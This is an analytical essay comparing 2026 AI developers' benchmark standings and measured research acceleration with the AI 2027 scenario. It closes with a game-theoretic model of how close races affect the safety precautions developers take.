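The timing strengthens the case a little. A company with a nine-month lead should have had a good enough model by the beginning of the year and, if it had thought to try the problem, could have published the result long before its rival could. But the two companies may have used very different amounts of computing power or made very different numbers of attempts, and we can't tell either from a finished proof.

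Skill at proofs also does not translate directly into skill at AI research, where OpenBrain has its lead. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many ideas and discard the ones that fail. AI researchers have to decide which experiments to run on scarce chips and whether a promising measurement is real, and Mythos had been poor at this in the spring. Two companies could therefore be equally good at proofs while one is months ahead in AI research.

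## Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain 3–9 months ahead of every other company, so comparing OpenAI with Anthropic tests only part of the prediction. Among models released by mid-August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's September data, at 162.48. The table lists the best model from each of seven other developers by that date and how far it trailed Fable 5, converted to time at 14 points a year.

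| Developer | Best model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Distance (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.71 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.33 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.12 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.42 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.15 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | 155.18 | 6.3 |
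| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.16 | 6.3 |

Two American companies shared the lead that month, and the other six developers were all within AI 2027's range. The scenario's gap therefore fits those six much better than it fits the company in second place. The order of the six is uncertain because only 2.2 points separate them, while Epoch's interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7.

The table understates Google's position because it lists Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the company's smaller, cheaper models. Google's next full-sized model was six weeks away.

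### Google after Gemini 3

Google DeepMind lost first place on the ECI three weeks after releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but it stayed close for the rest of the winter. At the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* judged Anthropic, Google and OpenAI effectively tied on model quality, with xAI fourth and Meta fifth. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that helped write AI 2027's timeline forecast.

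Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February. It ranked third on the ECI at release, 1.4 months behind the leader, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page. It came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

Google's best ECI score then did not rise for 175 days. GPT-5.4 Pro left Google 3.4 months behind on 5 March, and the gap grew to 6.1 months in April and 6.7 in June as OpenAI and Anthropic released better models. Google released Flash models in this period. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost equaled Gemini 3.1 Pro in May, but by then it ranked only ninth, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page.

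Google had meant to release a larger model sooner. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the next major release would come in June. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that the model, widely expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out, and that poor morale at Google DeepMind contributed to the delay. According to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), Google's best model in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index, and Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 had just passed it.

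On 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model an index score of 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven months earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro had led an easier version of the index. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses and consumers could all use the model.

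Epoch's index also showed Google close to the lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Google's Argon had scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first. If Astra was still 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, as it had been in September, Google was 1.7 months behind, its smallest gap since February.

Argon may have been weaker than these scores suggest. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found it lacking in internal tests, though Google called the report inaccurate. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests, and Argon went from level with Astra to seven points behind it. Heavy training for public benchmarks would explain the drop, but so would the new version's extra weight on long, multi-step tasks. Either way, the employees' complaint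 looks more plausible than it did in September.

Google soon caught up, releasing Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and nine more than Argon. Carbon came first on four of the index's nine tests, including the one on scientific research tasks. It was second only to Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, an area where Google had been weak.

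The one-point lead was too small to mean much, and it lasted less than three weeks, because Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was first by the middle of November. Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that it ranked third on the Intelligence Index. Its score was therefore between Carbon's 59 and the 62 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, or 3 to 6 points behind Fable 5.2. At the rate the best score was rising that autumn, Google was one to two months behind.

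From March until at least the end of August, Google looked like one of OpenBrain's rivals in AI 2027, more than three months behind and mostly falling further back. By November it was among the leaders again. None of OpenBrain's American competitors recovers like this in the scenario.

### xAI and Meta

No xAI model has held the top ECI score in Epoch's September data. xAI's gap to the leader changed a lot with each release, as these figures for the main Grok models show.

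| Date in Epoch's data | Model | ECI | Months behind, the day before | Months behind, on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Grok 3 | 139.07 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | 146.91 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 17 February 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 152.09 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 153.90 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 7.4 | 5.4 |

People have counted xAI among the leaders because of Grok 4, which kept the company within three months of first place on the ECI from 9 July to 17 November 2025. xAI has not been that close at any other time up to the end of August 2026. It did better in other rankings, leading METR's time-horizon measure for 27 days in 2025, and Grok 4 scored above OpenAI's o3 in Epoch's December 2025 edition. But no xAI model scored higher than Grok 4 in Epoch's data for the next seven months, during which the best score rose by almost 9 points.

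Opinions differ on whether Grok 4.6 changed this. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), which uses xAI's new name, gave the model 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5. But on the ECI, Grok 4.6 was 4.9 points, or 4.2 months, behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grok 4.6's best results were on multi-step work. It came second to Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis's test of professional tasks, which then had a large weight in the company's Intelligence Index, and it cost customers at least 60% less per token than Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A business might reasonably have called it a frontier model. As evidence about research, the ECI's larger gap is more convincing, because the gap on the Intelligence Index moved toward it in October. On the version of the index with mostly private tests, Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five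 places, and Argon came next with 50.

xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder were both out by then. Artificial Analysis ranked the two of them ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on its office-work test, AA-Briefcase. If it had also scored them on the whole index, neither can have had more than 50 points, against 58 for the leader. That is a gap of at least two and a half months at the autumn's pace.

Meta had a much larger gap to close than xAI. Its Llama 4 Maverick was 9.9 months behind the leader when it came out in April 2025, and Epoch's data contain no other Meta model for a year. By 7 April 2026 Meta was almost 22 months behind. The next day it released Muse Spark, and the gap fell to 5.1 months. Meta must have been improving its internal models for much of that year, so the 22-month gap reflects its release schedule more than its research. Still, a rich company went from far behind to the middle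 of AI 2027's range with one model. Muse Spark 1.2 was no closer to the leader in August than Muse Spark had been in April, which suggests that the last few months of a gap are harder to close.

### China's best models and DeepCent

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. The actual gap depended heavily on the day. On 1 July 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, 7.7 months behind Claude Fable 5. Fifteen days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the gap fell to 4.4 months. The average for June, July and August was 5.9 months, almost exactly what AI 2027 predicted.

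The other way of measuring also gives a lag of 4.4 months for Kimi K3. The frontier passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, 133 days before Moonshot reached that level.

The match would be less close in other months. China's best model was 2.5 months behind when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and 9.2 months behind in late April 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap between open-weight and closed models on the ECI has stayed at roughly 3–7 months since R1. AI 2027's six months is toward the top of that range, and was a reasonable guess in April 2025, when R1 had recently made the gap look very small.

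China's AI industry looks less centralized than in AI 2027, where the government has begun merging the country's AI companies under DeepCent by this point. In Epoch's data, the company with the best Chinese score changed six times between January and July 2026, among DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. In August, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were within two months of each other. Moonshot led for much of the year, but AI 2027 did not name it as an example of a possible DeepCent.

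The Chinese companies were also closer to the American followers than one might expect from the scenario, in which DeepCent gets ahead of OpenBrain's American rivals in 2027 with the help of a stolen model. In August 2026, Kimi K3 was already level with the best models Google, xAI and Meta had released. Google has since pulled ahead of it, but that summer the second tier included both American and Chinese companies.

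### Why the Chinese gap may be wider than the scores

Most estimates of China's position compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is reasonable for 2026 because the best open-weight models were Chinese. Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months on the ECI, and later four, though converting the later gap from index points to months gives almost seven. Even on this general index, the gap could therefore be larger than DeepCent's.

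The best open-weight model trails the leader by more when the tests are private. It was 3 points behind on the last mostly public version of the Intelligence Index and 12 points behind on the next version, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the change, puts the best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, at 32 points. At the autumn's pace, 12 points takes a little under four months and 26 points takes about eight.

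Epoch had already seen some evidence that makers of open-weight models train more for public benchmarks, and the new index fits that pattern. But the index also gave more weight to long tasks, and these models may be worse at those. The results varied by test. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is also private, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

The gap is also wider in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with closed models from 6–7 months earlier. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI estimated a gap of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities in a model without the same safeguards. The two estimates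 overlap, but only AISI's shows the gap shrinking.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks and found a larger gap than the ECI did. Interconnects traces much of the difference to three of them: a set of hacking challenges that CAISI ran only in part, CAISI's own private test, and a set of visual puzzles that CAISI scored in an unusual way. The poor result on the private test fits the pattern on the Intelligence Index. The other two results are weaker evidence because different choices by CAISI could have changed them. Interconnects also points out that CAISI and Epoch both use simple, standard set-ups, so neither measures how well a model does with tools built around it.

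Chinese companies also trail in sales. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Sales are a poor measure of capability, though, because Chinese companies charge less and let people download many of their models for free.

Unreleased models could matter more than any of this. AI 2027 compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best model, whether or not it is public. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which became the best Chinese model. It was 6.6 months behind the best public model and 8.7 months behind Mythos, using Naam's rough estimate of 161 for Mythos's score. Z.ai and its Chinese rivals may also have had better models in development, but they would have needed one about 3 points better than GLM-5.1 to narrow the gap to DeepCent's six months.

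## Whether faster AI research at one company becomes a lasting lead

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within about two months of one another on public scores. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect even a lead that small to grow, because the leader's best model speeds up the work on its next one.

Within a week of the scenario's publication, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives its writer's views rather than the institute's, objected to this part of it. The writer accepted most of the story, including a strong chance that AI kills nearly everyone, but thought it badly wrong to have one company leading and all others at least three months behind. OpenAI had once been clearly ahead but no longer was, and the writer expected whatever had closed that gap to keep working. Researchers take what they know to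 new employers despite non-disclosure agreements, and they talk at parties. Companies publish some of their results, and spies steal others.

The essay acknowledges that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the gaps to widen once access to the best models began to compound. In a reply, a commenter who is apparently one of the scenario's authors conceded that the race was closer than he had realized. He still thought one company would probably lead by a couple of months again within a few years, because a tie between the leaders is unusual, but this is a weaker claim than saying the lead would compound.

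Some of the disagreement comes from measuring leads in months. If two companies have the same chips and equally good staff, and each one's pace depends only on how good its own AI is, a company that starts two months behind will stay two months behind, however fast both are moving. But the gap in capability grows as they speed up, because each makes more progress in two months. A two-month lead is 2.3 points on the ECI at its normal pace and 4.7 points at twice that pace.

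Similarly, in AI 2027's figures, OpenBrain's American rivals are about as far behind in July 2027 as in late 2025, even though OpenBrain's research has become much faster. DeepCent falls to half OpenBrain's pace, but mainly because it has too few chips. So for a lead measured in months to grow, the leader needs an advantage besides being ahead, such as more computing power or a better way of using AI in research.

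### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up one particular company comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

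In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

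The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep and mean that Anthropic has sped up less than 1.9 suggests. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the broader index underrates Anthropic. In either case, 1.4 does not measure how fast the rivals are progressing.

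The result also depends partly on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, he thinks, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, left Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models out of METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the points quite well. If that is right, some of the doubling was a one-time gain, perhaps from building a bigger model.

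METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

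Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it and most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its methods would work at other companies that learned of them, as the 2025 essay supposed.

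Anthropic had been more cautious in public, describing the speed-up from AI in the public version of its August risk report as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a doubling, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in it. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

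### What a doubling requires

To double its rate of AI progress, a company must speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Since AI help affects only the algorithms, doubling overall progress means finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Like Greenblatt's formula, Cotra's calculation also allows for the chips that experiments need. If experiments and labor matter equally, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

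speed-up in labor = (speed-up in algorithms)²

That comes to between 4 and 9. Cotra raises it to around 10 because a company that finds ideas faster also runs out of easy ones faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, from using internal models, but staff reports have a poor record. In April they had reported a fourfold gain, which Redwood Research found very hard to believe.

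METR's Kwa (2026) studied the same question using code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about the code is a large one, because AI can produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

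Cotra's point about easy ideas implies that a company that doubles its research pace needs steadily better AI help to maintain it, because each improvement takes more work to find than the last. If the help stopped improving, the company would slow down, and rivals could catch up partly by copying ideas that took the company a lot of work to find.

### Ahead of the scenario, but not of the rivals

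Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project used METR's doubling and its 80% figure to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Taking the 80% as a share of the doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They put this speedup five months ahead of the project's own AI 2027 scenario.

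Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, the most aggressive one. The forecasters now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

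The five-month figure depends on how one converts a speed-up in algorithm research into a speed-up in overall progress. AI 2027 treats algorithms as half of progress, so for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast, algorithm research must go 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain's research speed-up is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it would reach 2.4 around autumn 2026. By that conversion, Anthropic is about on schedule. Lifland and colleagues must be converting differently, so it is probably safer to conclude that Anthropic is at least keeping up with the scenario.

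In either case, the comparison is between Anthropic and a fictional company's timetable, so it doesn't measure how far Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI or Google. If all three had sped up by a factor of 1.7, they would be equally early relative to that timetable, and none would have gained on the others.

A company's lead depends on how much faster it progresses than its rivals. For example, if two companies start level and one then progresses at twice the old rate while the other progresses at 1.4 times the old rate, the first company's lead grows at 0.6 times the old rate.

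| After | Faster company's progress, in months at the old rate | Slower company's progress | Time the slower company needs to reach the faster one's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.3 months |
| 6 months | 12.0 | 8.4 | 2.6 months |
| 12 months | 24.0 | 16.8 | 5.1 months |

After six months, the slower company is behind by 3.6 months of progress at the old rate. Working at 1.4 times that rate, it would need 2.6 months to reach the faster company's current position. After seven months, the lead is three months, the minimum in AI 2027. So a difference of this size would be enough to give one company a lead like OpenBrain's within a year, if the difference lasted and the slower company learned nothing from the faster one. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured OpenAI or Google in the way METR measured Anthropic.

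### Whether OpenAI and Google have sped up too

Public scores allow a rough comparison. The scores used here are each company's best in Epoch's September data at the start and end of an eleven-month period, which begins in the same month as METR's acceleration.

| Developer | Best ECI on 1 October 2025 | Best ECI on 31 August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 146.93 | 162.48 | 15.6 |
| OpenAI | 150.00 | 161.71 | 11.7 |
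| Google DeepMind | 145.84 | 157.12 | 11.3 |

The frontier's normal pace would have added 12.8 points on the ECI over the period. Anthropic gained the most, a third more than OpenAI, but it started 3.1 points behind, so most of the extra gain went into catching up and it finished only 0.8 points ahead. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI back in front.

That pattern is the starting point for what I think is the most serious challenge to METR's explanation.

 

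nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread whose relevant comment dates from November 2026, points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Nobody credited the first change to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So the second might be the same advance, reinforcement learning on a large scale to make models reason, reaching Anthropic a year late. The industry as a whole has sped up once, not twice.

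METR's view that other causes probably contributed in late 2025 fits this quite well. The disagreement is about why Anthropic is still moving at the faster pace a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI progressed at its new, faster pace for about a year while Anthropic kept to its old one, so 2025 also provides evidence of what a difference in pace does. At the end of that period, in October 2025, OpenAI was 2.9 months ahead of Anthropic, and eight months later it was slightly behind. OpenAI's lead stayed that small partly because Anthropic had been ahead at the start. The parallel with AI 2027 isn't exact, since rivals can copy a training method but not a model that its developer keeps private. However, rivals had their own models that were nearly as good.

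In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures of activity.

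OpenAI's follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), was more mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model efficiently. OpenAI said humans were still central.

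*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) presents the November data as evidence against METR. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July, and the lines of code changed per contributor suggested an eightfold gain, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, a similar speedup should be visible at OpenAI. This is a fair argument, but the flat count of experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because chips may limit how many experiments a company can run, and AI could still help researchers choose or design them better.

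Pre-training figures from OpenAI point the opposite way. The company released the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, in this case in a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. An unreleased model had reached 0.732, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026), which cited data that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. Pachocki warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027.

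OpenAI's pre-training clearly changed in 2026, but AI help may not be the reason. Larger training runs would also lower the measure, and part of the fall may be recovery from the pre-training problems OpenAI reportedly had through much of 2025. OpenAI's ECI scores did not start rising seven times as fast.

Google reports a smaller effect. Its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, the model Kavukcuoglu announced in October, says that AI had not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved.

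Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google and thinks they look far too high. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models of September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for its real research tasks and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Such short times are compatible with models finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, because 80% reliability is a much stricter standard. The gap suggests that AI research contains a lot of work that benchmarks miss, and METR's doubling also concerns well-specified tasks.

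Naam considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would reconcile METR's findings with the data from those two companies and make Anthropic look a lot like OpenBrain. But Anthropic was only about a month ahead of OpenAI on public scores in November, so most of such a lead would have to be in unreleased models.

### Chips, secrecy and imitation

Computing power is the most obvious thing that could put one company well ahead of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue pays for much of this, and in the spring Todd put revenue growth at about tenfold a year for Anthropic and three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

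If the two companies started with equal computing power and these rates translated directly into chips, Anthropic would have a third more chips after a year. If experiments and labor matter equally, as Cotra assumes, using a third more chips for experiments would make research about 15% faster. Research could be up to a third faster if the extra chips also ran a third more AI researchers who were as useful as the existing ones. Either speedup is well short of the twofold difference between OpenBrain and DeepCent, but its effect would accumulate over a few years.

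The second use of chips is becoming more important. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users spend $23,000 a day. When AI help costs that much, a company with spare chips can use more of it than an equally capable rival without them.

But no company seems likely to have such an advantage to itself. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch. OpenBrain's whole network in late 2025 is equivalent to 2.5 million H100s.

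Withheld models could also widen the gaps, and the public would learn of it late. METR's assessment covered several unreleased Anthropic models, and including them strengthens the case for an acceleration. But other companies also have models in development. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI each used one on 3-SAT, and both models were good enough to refute the same famous hypothesis.

However, ideas can still reach rivals by the routes that the 2025 essay described, and even a slow spread can limit a lead. Suppose every one of the leader's ideas reaches a rival with similar chips after three months. The rival then stays about three months behind, however quickly the leader works. To get further ahead, the leader has to slow the spread of its ideas, which is the purpose of Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI has been more open with some of its data, but it published measurements of its progress,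 not the methods behind it. Nobody has measured well how quickly methods spread between the companies.

The standings give an indirect estimate of how much faster Anthropic progressed than Google. On 19 February 2026, the two were almost level on the ECI, 0.4 points apart. Nine months later, Google was one to two months behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index. If Anthropic had progressed twice as fast as Google throughout, Google would have been four and a half months behind. The smaller gap suggests that Anthropic's released models improved only about 13–29% faster than Google's. This estimate is rough because the two indexes measure different things, and it excludes anything Anthropic had not released. Google had also been more than six months behind the leader in June, and it made up most of that gap while reporting no significant overall acceleration from AI.

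## Whether a close race makes it harder to slow down

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee can consider shelving Agent-4 because OpenBrain can give up some of its lead for safety, and the argument against shelving it concerns only China. If another American company were two weeks behind, shelving Agent-4 would also put that company in first place.

Suppose the leading company stops improving its AI for two months while its nearest rival continues at the normal pace of 1.17 ECI points a month.

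| Lead before the pause | Where such a lead occurred | After the pause | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | OpenBrain over its American rivals, July 2027 | Four months ahead | +4.7 |
| Two months | OpenBrain over DeepCent, September 2027 | Level | 0 |
| Two weeks | OpenAI over xAI, July 2025 | A month and a half behind | −1.8 |

The average gap between first and second place in 2025 was 2.2 months, so a real leader that paused for two months that year would usually have been about even with second place afterward. By the summer of 2026, it would have lost first place. If AI doubled everyone's pace, the company in the last row would end up 3.5 points behind.

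In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the President gives OpenBrain its competitors' chips to make up for the time lost by slowing down. A company with several equally advanced competitors can't expect the same help.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions AI developers take. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

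A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the second-best team is behind the leader by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the leader can be this safe without losing:

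leader's safety = gap / enmity

If the gap is larger than the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

The model has no unit of time, but we can add one by assuming that skipping all precautions saves a team four months. A two-month lead is then a gap of 0.5, and a two-week lead is a gap of about 0.125.

| Lead | Gap | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
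|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Two months | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Two weeks | 0.125 | 75% | 87.5% |

At an enmity of 1, the leader spends exactly as much time on safety as it has in lead, so a two-month lead covers two of the four months of precautions. At 0.5, it can spend twice that long, because the second team would rather see a careful rival win than take the risks needed to beat it.

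Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, though they mention that it could vary. If it varies by rival, an American leader six months ahead of a Chinese developer is free to take every precaution, even at an enmity of 1. If the leader is only two weeks ahead of an American rival, it has that freedom only when the enmity between them is 0.125 or less. The American rival therefore limits the leader's precautions more, unless the two American companies hardly mind which of them wins.

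### More teams and more information

The model also gives the average risk before anyone knows how large the gap will be. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *n* teams, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at low µ | Chance of disaster at higher µ |
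|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − µn/((n+1)(en−e+1)), if µ < en−e+1 | (en−e+1)^n / ((n+1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)^(n+1) / (e(n+1)µ^n) |

With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these results.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
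| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams then cut corners and the winner among five is rarely weak.

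Knowing more about rivals can also increase the risk. At µ = 5, the risk is 22% when five teams know one another's capabilities and 1% when each knows only its own. A leader that doesn't know a rival is close behind has no reason to cut its precautions in response.

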